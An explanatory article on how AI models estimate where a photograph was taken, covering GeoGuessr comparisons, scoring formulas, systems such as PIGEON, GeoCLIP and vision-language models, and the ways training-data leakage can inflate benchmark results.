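# How AI models locate photographs from cues that people do not notice

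## What it means to locate a photograph from its pixels

Image geolocation is the task of estimating where someone took a photograph from the picture alone. The answer is usually a latitude and a longitude, but sometimes only a country or a city. People and machines both work from cues, which are properties of the scene or the image that make some places more likely than others, such as a coconut palm or a double white line down the middle of a road. Work on worldwide geolocation goes back to 2008, when James Hays and Alexei Efros built IM2GPS, a program that compared a new photograph with about six million pictures from the photo site Flickr whose locations were known. Since then, a specialised model has beaten a professional player of a geography game, and general-purpose AI assistants now attempt the task on any picture a user uploads.

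Two quicker ways of finding a photograph's location do not count as locating it from its pixels. Many phones write GPS coordinates into the image file's metadata, where anyone who has the file can read them without looking at the picture. One can also search the web for the same photograph and copy the location from the page where it appears. To prevent these shortcuts, *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test for AI models, runs offline, so a model cannot query a map service or search the web. Its tools return views of the scene and never coordinates, and the views leave out the address box and road labels of Google's interface. For 160 of its 282 tasks, it also excludes places whose opening view showed a famous landmark.

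A photograph can be located by matching it to a known place or by reading cues about the kind of place it shows. The lecture *Geolocation* (Hays, 2026) uses the example of a photograph that the explorer Frederick Cook presented as the summit of Denali, in Alaska, around 1906. Fifty years later, Bradford Washburn matched it to a small rock pinnacle more than 19 miles from the peak, at an altitude of only 5,400 feet. *Life* magazine also noted in a 1956 caption that the soft snowdrifts and rock strata were of a type found only at low altitudes. Those cues would have counted against Cook even if nobody had found the pinnacle.

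Even when a model is given only the pixels, it may rely on something close to a memory of particular places, which training can leave it with. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023), which presents a geolocation model of the same name, reports how many test photographs came from within 100 metres of a training photograph. The share was between 58 and 77 percent on four standard test sets, and 8 percent on a fifth, which consists of street-level images. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 534 of the 4,536 images in one popular test set also appear in the training collection that researchers usually pair with it. When a model locates one of those images correctly, it is hard to tell whether it worked out the location or remembered the image.

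### Street View, GeoGuessr and its players

Much of the research uses Google Street View, a collection of 360-degree street-level panoramas that Google began publishing in 2007, most of them taken by cars with roof-mounted cameras. Google's *Turning 280 billion images into actionable infrastructure insights* puts the collection at over 280 billion images from more than 110 countries. It has large gaps, including mainland China and much of Russia and Africa, so "anywhere in the world" in this research tends to mean anywhere Street View covers.

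GeoGuessr is a game that the Swedish developer Anton Wallén built on Street View in 2013. According to GeoGuessr, players start at a random location, look for clues in "road signs, landscapes, architecture, and languages", and then mark their guess on a map. A closer guess earns more points, up to 5,000 a round. Some modes let players move along the road, some let them only turn and zoom, and some show a single still view, which is the most like locating an ordinary photograph. The game has had a world championship since 2023, most recently in Berlin in September 2026. *Geoguessr-Weltmeisterschaft in Berlin* (Catil, 2026) describes players who can locate a single Street View image within 60 seconds.

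Researchers compare models with these players for practical reasons. The game already asks for a point on the map and scores it. GeoGuessr also sorts players by skill, adjusting their ratings after each ranked game according to the result and the strength of the opponent. Its Champion Division held the top 0.01 percent of players when Haas and colleagues tested PIGEON. Almost any model would look superhuman against weaker players, and Haas and colleagues remark that top players do "orders of magnitude" better than the people in an earlier comparison from 2018. Just as usefully, expert players can explain how they locate a photograph. They have written public guides to the world's bollards, poles and road lines, which record what a very good human observer notices.

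Comparisons between models and expert players are never quite fair to either side. In the championship rounds that Mao and colleagues reused, the humans had one minute and a map to click on, while the models had up to 40 steps and had to state coordinates without a map. In its live games, PIGEON worked from four still images per location, while its opponents could move around the scene. Some of the experts' skill is also specific to Street View. One of the players whose reasoning Hays presents placed a tropical road in a US territory partly because the bed of Google's own truck was in the frame, a clue that would not appear in an ordinary holiday photo.

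### Scoring a guess

Every distance measure starts from the error of a single guess, the distance over the Earth's surface between the guessed point and the true one. On a sphere of radius *r* (6,371 km for the Earth), for points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂, it is

$$d = r \arccos\big(\sin\phi_1 \sin\phi_2 + \cos\phi_1 \cos\phi_2 \cos(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\big)$$

Researchers then summarize many such errors, most commonly as the shares of guesses that fall within 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km of the true location. The literature labels these distances street, city, region, country and continent level. The labels are loose, since a circle with a 750 km radius around Brussels includes Paris, London, Amsterdam and Berlin.

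Haas and colleagues use the median distance error as their main measure. Half the guesses fall within this distance of the true location. The median can differ greatly from the mean. On the same 5,000 locations, PIGEON's median error was 44 km and its mean error was 252 km. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) explains that a few predictions on the wrong continent dominate the mean. A model with a low median error can therefore still make some very bad guesses.

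Country accuracy doesn't measure how far a guess is from the true location. In *X Marks the Spot*, for instance, a program checks whether the guessed coordinates lie in the right country. For a photograph of a street in Strasbourg, a guess 5 km away across the Rhine in Germany counts as wrong, while a guess of Vladivostok for a photograph of Moscow counts as right.

The last measure is the GeoGuessr score. The company does not publish its rule, so Haas and colleagues recorded results from the game and worked out a formula that approximately reproduces them on the world map, where *x* is the error in kilometres:

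$$\text{score}(x) = 5000 \cdot e^{-x/1492.7}$$

For a guess that misses by 500 m, the exponent is −0.5/1492.7, or about −0.0003, and the score is 4,998 out of 5,000. A guess that misses by 5 km scores 4,983. The scores differ by only 15 points, although the smaller error puts a searcher within a few streets of the right place and the larger one could put them on the other side of a city. The score halves about every 1,035 km.

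| Error | Smallest standard radius that includes it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 1 km (street) | 4,998 |
| 5 km | 25 km (city) | 4,983 |
| 50 km | 200 km (region) | 4,835 |
| 500 km | 750 km (country) | 3,577 |
| 2,000 km | 2,500 km (continent) | 1,309 |
| 5,000 km | none | 175 |

An average score therefore mostly measures how rarely a player makes a large error. One guess on the far side of the globe in every hundred rounds lowers the average by about 50 points, over three times what a model would lose by missing every location by 5 km instead of 500 m. The 1 km figure is a better measure of whether a model can find a street.

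Mao and colleagues give a more general version, 5000 · exp(−10*d*/*D*), in which *D* is the diagonal of the smallest latitude–longitude rectangle that contains the map. For the world map, *D* is 14,916.862 km, so *D*/10 is within a tenth of a percent of the constant that Haas and colleagues use. On a map of a single country, *D* is smaller and the same error lowers the score more, so scores from different maps are not comparable.

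### What "not noticing" can mean

A model starts from a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel, not from objects such as palms and road lines. The part of the model called the vision encoder turns this grid into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for pictures with similar content. PIGEON uses an encoder called CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. A vision-language model, or VLM, typically joins a vision encoder to a language model, so it can take pictures and text together and answer in text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all work this way, and unlike PIGEON they can give reasons along with a guess.

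A model and a person do not get quite the same information from a photograph. PIGEON's encoder works on squares of 336 by 336 pixels, so it never receives some of the detail a person could find by zooming in on the original. But a regular difference of one brightness step in 256, which nobody would see, can change the numbers in an embedding.

When people say that a model picks up on things nobody notices, they may have any of three situations in mind.

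The cue may be in plain view and have a name, but be known only to experts. Hays shows a rural scene with a wooden electricity pole that most people would ignore. Three expert players all picked it out. One wrote of white insulators "that look like birds", and another called the arrangement unique to South Africa, which was the right country. Given the same picture, ChatGPT 5 listed gum trees, fence posts and red-brown soil and guessed South Australia. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another VLM, correctly guessed South Africa but did not mention the poles, so it is unclear whether they influenced its guess.

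A cue may also be visible but too small, or too spread out over the picture, for anyone to put into words. Hays calls the human version of this "vibes". A player might glance at an empty road, think of southern Ukraine, and only afterwards find the whitewashed walls and grey metal roofs that support the idea. The overall mix of colours, verges and building shapes could have prompted the guess, but the player may be unable to say what did. Hays suspects that VLMs also guess this way more often than their explanations suggest. This suspicion comes from reading the explanations, not from an experiment on what produced the guesses.

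The remaining possibility is a cue below what people can see at all. Camera sensors offer a candidate. No two respond to light in exactly the same way, so each leaves a faint fixed pattern in its pictures, and if a single Street View car had covered a whole region, that pattern would predict the region. Jiang and colleagues note that images from one vehicle share sensors, and they found that some geolocation methods do better when their reference pictures include others by the same photographer. But a photographer's pictures also share habits of framing and a home region, both of which anyone can see. Their result is consistent with an invisible cue and does not establish one. (The boundary also moves with the viewer: a pattern that nobody sees at normal size may be obvious after enlarging the picture and turning up the contrast.)

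Finding out which of these explains the models' accuracy matters for privacy. Someone who wants to post a photograph without revealing the town can crop out a road sign once they know it matters. Cropping helps much less if the model relies on the photograph's general look, and nobody can check by eye whether they have removed a pattern they cannot see.

One way to find out which kind of cue a model uses is to change the photograph and see whether the guess moves. Accuracy figures are not enough, since a median error of 44 km could come from any mixture of the three kinds of cue. Asking the model doesn't help either, if Hays is right that a VLM's reasons are "rationalizations, not introspection". If a model relies on the insulators, painting them out should shift its guess, and a person who learns about them should get better at recognizing South Africa. If it relies on a diffuse look, covering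 any one patch should matter little, and people who have seen a lot of the country should beat chance without being able to say how. If it relies on an invisible pattern, destroying that pattern should make the model less accurate and leave human players as good as before. A tiny pixel change that throws the model off by a continent would prove that the model is sensitive to things people cannot see, but not that its original, correct guess depended on them.

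## How a network turns a photograph into coordinates

Geolocation systems differ mainly in how they turn the list of numbers describing a photograph into a point on the map. In 2008, IM2GPS computed features its designers chose by hand, found the Flickr pictures with the most similar features, and estimated the location from their coordinates.

This method, called retrieval, can be very precise when the collection holds a picture of the same scene and badly wrong when it doesn't. *GeoRouter* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. For an old photograph of an airstrip in dry country, the retrieval system GeoRanker matched the outline of the mountains and came within 2.4 km, while the VLM Gemini 2.5 Flash missed by 7,185 km. For a seaside restaurant, GeoRanker picked a lookalike 9,022 km away, while Gemini came within 1.4 km.

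Nobody could collect reference photographs of the whole world, so much of the work after 2008 covered only single cities or one kind of terrain, such as mountains or deserts. In 2016 three researchers at Google instead built PlaNet, dividing the world map into regions, or geocells, and training a neural network to choose among them. The network learned its own features from the pixels, so people no longer decided which properties of a picture to use.

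Training a network to output latitude and longitude directly works poorly. If half the photographs of a certain kind of green hillside come from Ireland and half from New Zealand, a network that minimises its average squared error will output the average of the two locations, which is in the sea off Sri Lanka. A classifier can instead give each country a probability of one half. *Around the World in 80 Timesteps* (Dufour, Picard and colleagues, 2024) lists results for direct regression and for a hybrid of classification and regression on the same street-level photographs. Direct regression found the right country for 56.5 percent of them and the right city for 0.7 percent. The hybrid found the right country for 68.0 percent and the right city for 5.9 percent.

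The last step of a geocell classifier is a short calculation. Write *f* for the photograph's embedding. Each cell *i* has its own list of weights *w*ᵢ and a constant *b*ᵢ, which training adjusts, and its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot f + b_i)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot f + b_j)}$$

PlaNet output the centre of the most likely cell, so even a correct choice could miss by half the cell's width. Smaller cells reduce that error, but each one then has fewer training photographs, and the network has more cells to distinguish. Ordinary classification also penalises a guess one cell away as heavily as one on another continent.

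### PIGEON, step by step

PIGEON is a geocell classifier with a retrieval step at the end. Haas and colleagues trained it on 100,000 GeoGuessr locations, with four images per location taken 90 degrees apart. The CLIP encoder turns each image into an embedding, PIGEON averages the four embeddings, and a single linear layer computes a probability for each of 2,203 geocells.

The cells follow administrative borders instead of a grid. Road markings and signs tend to change at borders, and many borders run along rivers and mountain ranges. The algorithm starts with the smallest districts in a public database and merges neighbours until every cell holds a minimum number of training locations, but never merges across a national border. In cities, one district can hold far too many locations, so Haas and colleagues split these districts with OPTICS, a clustering program that finds groups of training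 locations lying close together. A group becomes a new cell if both it and the remainder stay above the minimum size. The algorithm draws the boundary by giving each training location all the ground closer to it than to any other.

Haas and colleagues then changed the labels so that near misses would cost less than far ones. Normally the true cell has a label of 1 and every other cell 0. In PIGEON the label of cell *i* is

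$$y_i = \exp\left(-\frac{d_i - d_{\text{true}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where *d*ᵢ is the distance from the photo to the centre of cell *i*, *d*_true is the distance to the centre of the true cell, and the temperature τ is 75 km. The true cell still gets 1. A cell whose centre is 75 km farther from the photo than the true cell's centre gets a label of 0.37, one 150 km farther gets 0.14, and one 500 km farther gets about 0.001. (A label can exceed 1. If a photo lies near the edge of a large cell, the centre of the cell next door may be closer than its own.)

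The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i y_i \log p_i$$

Suppose a photograph has one neighbouring cell at 75 km and one distant cell whose label is almost zero. Two models both give the true cell a probability of 0.5. The first gives the neighbour 0.4 and the distant cell 0.1, and the second does the reverse. With ordinary labels, both have a loss of 0.69. With PIGEON's labels, the first has a loss of 1.03 and the second 1.54, so training favours the model whose mistakes are closer to the true location.

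Smoothing the labels also discourages the network from being certain about the true cell. The loss is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to the labels, so for a photo with cells at 0, 75 and 150 km the ideal output is 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the tests on 5,000 held-out locations, smoothing cut the median error from 148 to 131 km but lowered the share of guesses within 1 km from 1.28 to 0.92 percent (from 64 guesses to 46), a drop that could be chance.

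The encoder also got extra training. CLIP originally learned by matching pictures with captions. Its training raised the similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its own caption, and lowered the picture's similarity to the other captions in the batch. Haas and colleagues continued this training with about a million Street View images and captions that a program assembled from templates. Besides naming the region, a caption might include "This location has a temperate oceanic climate" or state that people there drive on the left. Some captions gave the compass direction or the month. The month was included to help keep the encoder from treating snow as a sign of polar latitudes, since a snowy picture with "December" in its caption may have been taken far from either pole.

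With no extra training, the finished system had a median error of 57.8 km. Training on captions that named only the location reduced this to 49.4 km, and adding climate, driving side and the other details to the captions reduced it to 44.4 km. The captions don't indicate which parts of the picture show the climate or the driving side, so the encoder can learn to use any pixels that reliably go with those words.

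The last stage turns a cell into a point. Within each cell, PIGEON groups the training locations into clusters and stores the average embedding of each cluster. For a new photograph, it takes the five most likely cells and finds the best-matching cluster in each. It then chooses one of these clusters based on match quality and cell probability, and returns the coordinates of the most similar training location inside it. This stage is retrieval again, but over a small part of the collection. It raised the share of guesses within 1 km from 1.3 to 4.8 percent and left the country-level results almost unchanged.

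Haas and colleagues measured the contributions by removing one component after another. Read in the order of building up, their results are as follows.

| Version of the system | Median error (km) | Right country (%) | Within 25 km (%) | Within 1 km (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder and rectangular cells | 148.0 | 72.1 | 24.1 | 1.3 |
| + distance-smoothed labels | 131.1 | 74.7 | 24.2 | 0.9 |
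| + four views instead of one | 60.8 | 87.6 | 32.5 | 1.1 |
| + training the encoder's last layer | 61.8 | 87.9 | 32.7 | 1.1 |
| + predicting climate, month, elevation etc. | 60.6 | 88.0 | 33.2 | 1.2 |
| + cells along borders | 55.5 | 89.4 | 34.5 | 1.2 |
| + caption training | 50.0 | 91.1 | 35.0 | 1.3 |
| + refinement within cells | 45.5 | 91.8 | 39.9 | 4.8 |
| + freezing the last layer again | 44.4 | 92.0 | 40.4 | 5.4 |

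Using photos facing four directions gave by far the largest improvement, but this isn't possible when only one photo is available. The improvement from each change also depends on the order in which the changes are added. Caption training reduces median error by 5.5 km in this sequence, but by 13.4 km when Haas and colleagues compare the finished system with and without it. This is probably because the finished system keeps the encoder frozen while learning the cells, so the encoder can adapt to geography only during caption training.

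### Matching a photograph to a coordinate

GeoCLIP (Vivanco Cepeda, Nayak and Shah, 2023) matches photographs to coordinates instead of cells. A second encoder turns a latitude and longitude into an embedding in the same format as a photograph's. Training on 4.72 million Flickr photographs pulls each photograph's embedding towards that of its own coordinates and away from those of other places. To locate a new picture, GeoCLIP compares it with a gallery of 100,000 coordinates and returns the best match.

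GeoCLIP resembles a geocell classifier, but the classifier stores a separate list of weights for each cell, while GeoCLIP computes the list from the coordinates and can therefore produce one for any point on Earth. What the encoder learns about one place also applies to nearby places. When Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, the share of guesses within 1 km of the true location fell only from 14.1 to 13.1 percent, compared with a fall from 10.5 to 5.1 percent for an older geocell classifier.

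When given plain latitude and longitude, the location encoder could place photographs on the right continent but put only 0.13 percent within 1 km of where they were taken. Such networks tend to learn functions that change slowly with their inputs, and two streets in one town have almost the same coordinates. Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues first converted the coordinates to a map projection that distorts areas less, which barely helped at this scale. They then replaced each position with the values of many sine and cosine waves at that position. The values of short waves differ noticeably from one street to the next, and the share within 1 km rose to 5.4 percent. Adding more wrong locations to each training comparison raised it to 9.8 percent, and combining coarse, medium and fine waves raised it to 14.1 percent.

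GeoCLIP can still return only a point in its gallery, which in these tests was built from the locations of the training photographs. If none of those photographs were taken in a particular valley, the best it can do for a new photograph of that valley is return the nearest point in the gallery.

### Generating a distribution over the globe

Dufour and colleagues borrowed a technique from image generators, which start with random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture appears. Their model starts with a random point on the globe and moves it in small steps towards where the photograph might have been taken.

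To train it, they take a photograph's true location and a random point, and pick a spot *x*ₜ somewhere on the shortest path between the two over the Earth's surface. The network ψ receives this spot, a number that gives its progress along the path, and the image embedding *c*. It learns to output the velocity *v* of a point travelling along that path:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \psi(x_t \mid c) - v(x_t) \big\rVert^2$$

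The model locates a new photograph by following the predicted velocity backwards from a random start. On a test set of street-level pictures, one step gave an average GeoGuessr-style score of 591, 16 steps gave 3,744, and further steps barely raised the score.

The same network can also compute a probability density for any place on Earth. A picture of the Eiffel Tower produces a sharp peak, and a featureless beach produces a thin spread along most of the world's coastlines. For the inside of an American football stadium, the density is highest around several cities with well-known teams. Geocell classifiers also produce a distribution, so Dufour and colleagues are a little unfair in calling earlier methods deterministic. PIGEON, for example, gives one probability for each of its 2,203 cells instead of a smooth density. Haas and colleagues used the spread of those probabilities to find the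 hardest pictures, which included tunnels, forests and open water.

A good distribution and a good guess need different settings. Dufour and colleagues can sharpen the distribution around its peaks, which improves the score but makes the distribution a worse account of where such photographs come from, so they sharpen it only when they want a guess rather than probabilities. Retrieval remains better at close range. On the street-level test, the generative model found the right country more often than a retrieval system did (76.2 against 73.4 percent), but the right city far less often (5.4 against 19.9 percent).

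### Models that write their way to a location

A vision-language model writes coordinates as text, one piece after another, so it needs neither a photo collection nor a list of cells. It can also write down reasons first. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization*, asked an open model with 7 billion parameters to name the country, region and city before giving coordinates. The share of guesses within 25 km of the true location rose from 24.3 to 33.7 percent. The gain was smaller with a 32-billion-parameter version, and the share within 750 km fell slightly.

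Training a VLM on correct answers is an awkward way to teach it distance. The loss applies to pieces of text, so it contains no measure of how many kilometres a wrong digit adds to the error. Wu and colleagues therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning for their system, Geo-R. The model writes several answers for the same photograph, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The score for an error of *d* kilometres is

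$$r(d) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.5\,\dfrac{d}{750} & d \le 750 \\[4pt] 0.5 - 0.3\,\dfrac{d-750}{1750} & 750 < d \le 2500 \\[4pt] 0.2 - 0.2\,\dfrac{d-2500}{17500} & d > 2500 \end{cases}$$

so a guess 75 km off earns 0.95 and a guess 2,500 km off earns 0.2. If all the answers for a photograph score the same, the model learns nothing from it. Famous places cause this often, so Wu and colleagues built a harder training set from pictures taken more than 200 km from the places that an untrained model already located correctly. In a 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on 200,000 of these pictures raised the share within 1 km from 12.6 to 14.8 percent. With only 10,000 pictures it made the same model worse.

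The program multiplies this score by 1 if the answer contains one properly formatted pair of coordinates, and by 0 if it doesn't. Wu and colleagues say that their reward also accounts for faithful reasoning, but neither factor depends on the reasons. A model that wrote about palm trees but chose its answer because of the sky would earn the same reward as one that used the palms. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models*, add a reward for mentioning things that a separate object detector can find in the picture. This discourages a model from inventing palm trees, but a palm tree that is in the picture may still have had no influence on the guess. Yu, Yang and colleagues also observe that reasoning VLMs do best with landmarks and signs, while methods that give a VLM similar-looking retrieved photographs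 do better with subtle patterns. If that holds generally, the VLMs that write out their reasons are the kind that make least use of cues people overlook.

Some recent VLMs can consult maps while they reason. In *Thinking with Map*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave one a map search. On the harder street photographs in their Chinese test set, this raised the share of guesses within 500 m from 0.2 to 10.8 percent, but lowered the share within 750 km from 52.8 to 38.3 percent because wrong search results led the model far astray. Reinforcement learning then raised the two shares to 12.3 and 67.2 percent, though half of the benchmark served as training data, which helps on the other half. Systems like this can get much of their precision from looking things up. In *SpotAgent* (Jia, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 59 percent of the test runs used only a tool that converts place names into coordinates.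 In those runs the model had apparently recognised or read a name, and the map service supplied the exact position.

Researchers have tested many of these systems on IM2GPS3k, a set of about 3,000 Flickr photographs. The table gives the percentage of each system's guesses that fell within each distance of the true location. The figures come from the GeoRouter paper, which collected them. PIGEOTTO has the same design as PIGEON, but it takes one image as input and was trained on Flickr and Wikipedia pictures.

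| System | Approach | 1 km | 25 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM2GPS, as revised in 2017 | retrieval | 7.2 | 19.4 | 38.9 | 55.9 |
| PlaNet (2016) | geocells | 8.5 | 24.8 | 48.4 | 64.6 |
| PIGEOTTO (2023) | geocells, then retrieval | 11.3 | 36.7 | 72.4 | 85.3 |
| GeoCLIP (2023) | coordinate matching | 14.1 | 34.5 | 69.7 | 83.8 |
| Geo-R (2026) | VLM with reinforcement learning | 18.1 | 41.5 | 75.3 | 86.4 |
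| GeoRanker (2025) | retrieval | 18.8 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 89.3 |
| GeoRouter (2026) | picks GeoRanker's or a VLM's answer | 20.8 | 50.5 | 80.4 | 90.7 |

Retrieval systems appear both at the bottom of this table and near the top, which suggests that better features have mattered more than the choice of design. The comparison is rough, though, since the systems differ in encoder, size and training data. GeoRouter leads because retrieval and VLMs fail on different photographs. A perfect chooser between GeoRanker and Gemini 2.5 Flash would put 54.6 percent of guesses within 25 km, compared with 43.1 percent for GeoRanker alone and 47.9 percent for Gemini alone.

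### Why training rewards any predictive feature

None of these training methods includes a test of whether a person could see the evidence. For a geocell classifier one can read this off the mathematics. Let *w*ᵢₖ be the weight that connects feature *k* to cell *i*. With ordinary labels, one photograph's contribution to the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{ik}} = (p_i - y_i)\, f_k$$

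and training moves the weight in the opposite direction. If feature *k* tends to be large in photographs from cell *i*, and the model gives that cell too little probability, then *p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ is negative and the weight goes up. It stops changing when the product averages zero over the training set, that is, when the feature no longer helps to correct the model's errors. The expression contains a probability, a label and the value of a feature. A double yellow line and a faint tint from a particular lens enter it in exactly the same way. (PIGEON's smoothed labels change the expression slightly, but they don't add anything about visibility.)

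The same is true of the other designs. GeoCLIP's training rewards whatever brings a photograph's embedding closer to its coordinates, and reinforcement learning rewards whatever shortens the distance between the guess and the true location. Snow predicts high latitudes well enough to be useful, and the encoder had no reason to treat it differently until Haas and colleagues added the month to their training captions to address this problem.

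A model may lack a feature even when using it would reduce its error. PIGEON's linear layer can use only what the encoder passes on, and CLIP learned from ordinary web captions, which seldom depend on lens tints. The encoder's low resolution also removes some fine patterns. And the model may learn an easy feature that leaves little error for a harder one to correct.

### How weak cues add up

A model may also be accurate without any single remarkable cue. Suppose two regions, A and B, and a set of cues *c*₁ to *c*ₙ that are independent, meaning that within either region the presence of one cue doesn't alter the chance of another. Bayes' rule then gives

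$$\frac{P(A \mid c_1,\dots,c_n)}{P(B \mid c_1,\dots,c_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{P(c_k \mid A)}{P(c_k \mid B)}$$

If each cue is 1.5 times as likely in A as in B, one cue shifts even odds only to 60–40. Ten such cues give odds of about 58 to 1, and twenty give 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1.

A geocell classifier is well suited to this kind of sum. From the formula for *p*ᵢ, the logarithm of the odds between two cells is

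$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = (w_A - w_B)\cdot f + b_A - b_B$$

which adds up one term for each feature, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds. A person who looks at the same picture will usually reason from a few striking things. People also have trouble learning such cues in the first place. If a certain kind of verge appears in 60 percent of the photographs from A and 40 percent of those from B, someone would need to tally it in roughly a hundred photographs from each region to have a good chance of confirming the difference. PIGEON had only about 45 training locations per cell on average, so it could not have learned every such cue for every cell either. But a cue that holds for a whole country draws on many cells at once.

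The figure of 3,300 to 1 is a best case, because it assumes that all twenty cues are present. With the 60 and 40 percent just mentioned, a typical photograph from A would show twelve of the twenty, and the eight missing ones would count against A. That leaves a net effect of four cues, or odds of 5 to 1. A model would have to check about a hundred such cues to reach 3,300 to 1 in a typical photograph. A model that covers the world also has to rule out more than one rival. If A is one of 2,203 cells that were equally likely beforehand, and all twenty cues are present and each is 1.5 times as likely in A as in any other cell, the probability of A is only 60 percent.

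Correlation between cues weakens the argument further. Pale soil, yellow grass and widely spaced trees all go with a dry climate, so after the first one the others say little that is new. If the twenty cues are really ten pairs of duplicates, the odds drop from 3,300 to 58 to 1, and if all twenty are signs of the same thing, they drop to 1.5 to 1. For partial correlation there is a convenient formula. If the cues are measurements with bell-curve variation, equally informative and with the same positive correlation ρ between every pair, then *n* of them are worth

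$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.2, twenty cues are worth about four, and however many more one adds, they are never worth more than five. Useful evidence has to come from different sources, for instance a plant, a road marking and a roof style. A trained classifier can allow for some of this, because it adjusts all its weights together and duplicate features end up sharing the credit.

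PIGEON's median error fell from 131 to 61 km when it used four views instead of one. This improvement would be expected if many weak cues add up, although the four views share a climate, a road and a camera, so they provide much less than four times the independent evidence. But views in every direction are also more likely to include a road sign or some other decisive object, and that alone might explain the improvement. The ablation cannot separate the two explanations.

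## Testing whether a model outperforms expert players

Expert players use many of the cues that other people overlook. If a model locates photographs no better than they do, cues known to some people may be enough to explain its accuracy. If it does clearly better, it has either learned about more places than they have or uses information in the photographs that they don't. To compare them fairly, a tester has to give both the same unfamiliar photographs, showing the same part of each scene, and make sure that neither has another way to learn the location.

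### Keeping the answer out of reach

GPS coordinates in the image file are the easiest leak to remove. For Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the blogger Scott Alexander took screenshots of his photographs, pasted them into a drawing program and saved them again to remove the original metadata. Another approach is to plant false coordinates and see whether the model relies on them. Sam Patterson, a highly rated GeoGuessr player, tried this in 2025 with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, after reminding it to read the file's metadata. In *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Willison quotes o3's reply that the coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok but the scene looked like Andean coffee country, so the coordinates had to be wrong. They were easy to dismiss because they were on the wrong continent. False coordinates 50 km from the true spot would be a harder test, because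 little in the picture would contradict them.

An assistant may also retain a user's home town from an earlier chat, or estimate the user's location from their internet address. Alexander guarded against both by choosing photographs that, with one exception, were taken at least a thousand miles from where he was. A cleaner method is to send each photograph from a server through the developer's programming interface, in a session with no history.

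Web search spoils a test of what a model can get from the pixels, though it is a legitimate tool for someone who only needs the location. In *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), an article by fact-checkers at the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), ChatGPT picked out the pier in an image of a Chilean seafront, then found a government decree that mentions a pier, a promenade and a boathouse in Bahía Porvenir. Search does not always help. When Mao and colleagues gave 13 models a search tool for GeoGuessr championship rounds, seven did better and six did worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 1,698 points to zero, which they attribute to agents using their limited steps on searching.

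How a test scores refusals can also decide the result. Mao and colleagues allowed models to answer "I do not know" and scored that as zero. On 80 locations the researchers had picked themselves, Grok 4.3 averaged 1,547 points overall but 4,419 on those it answered. The lower figure mostly measures how often the model declined to guess. The higher figure could overstate its ability if it declined the hardest locations.

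### Leakage from training data

Removing metadata does not affect what a model learned in training. Its training data may include the same photograph, another photograph of the same spot, or other pictures by the same photographer. A tester can exclude the same photograph by using unpublished pictures, or pictures taken after the model's training data ends. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* that few evaluations do this. For *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 220 photographs of their own for this purpose. But if an unpublished picture shows a famous beach, the training data may still include some of the photographs that thousands of other people have taken of it.

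Models can locate photographs much more accurately when their reference data include other images by the same photographers. Jiang and colleagues treated each uploading account as one photographer and checked five popular test sets. In four of them, between 56 and 98 percent of the test images came from accounts that had also supplied images for training or retrieval. For two of these sets, they removed the test photographers' images from the reference data and compared the results with a control in which they removed the same number of random images. On street-level pictures, PLONK, the generative model by Dufour and colleagues, identified the correct country for 73.2 percent of images with the control and 46.6 percent without the test photographers' images. On Flickr photographs, the retrieval system GeoRanker placed 25.1 percent within 1 km of their true location with the control and 12.1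 percent without the test photographers' images.

Two general-purpose VLMs rose to the top of both rankings although their accuracy did not improve. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, found the right country for 66.4 percent of the street-level images, which put it fourth before the change and first after it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks understate what VLMs can do relative to specialised models. That conclusion depends on VLMs having no similar advantage. They don't query the benchmark's reference images, but their developers trained them on enormous amounts of web data, which may well include pictures from the same accounts.

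Of the 92 papers in Jiang and colleagues' survey, 42 use the IM2GPS3k test set, which shares no photographers with its usual training set. But only 198 people took the 2,997 test photographs, so a model's score depends heavily on where those people traveled.

Captions may also leak the answer. Flickr users sometimes write coordinates in them, which a model trained on captioned pictures could have memorised. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test on Flickr photographs that excluded images whose captions a model might have memorised. Models trained with text still held more location information than models trained on images alone, so exact memorisation is unlikely to explain the difference. The test is weak evidence about commercial assistants, however, because outsiders cannot examine their embeddings.

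### Contests on Street View

PIGEON is the clearest case of a model beating top players. Haas and colleagues entered a PIGEON bot in 458 GeoGuessr duels without telling its opponents that they were playing a machine. Its median error was lower than the 151 km median of players in the Champion Division. The human medians were 174 km in the Master Division and 1,714 km in the much weaker Gold Division.

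Memorised locations can't explain much of the bot's success. Only 1.8 percent of the places in the duels were within 100 metres of a training location, and experienced players had probably seen some of the places before too. The players also had a better view because they could move along the road. But the time limit probably helped the bot, since a player might have only 15 seconds left to guess after the bot did.

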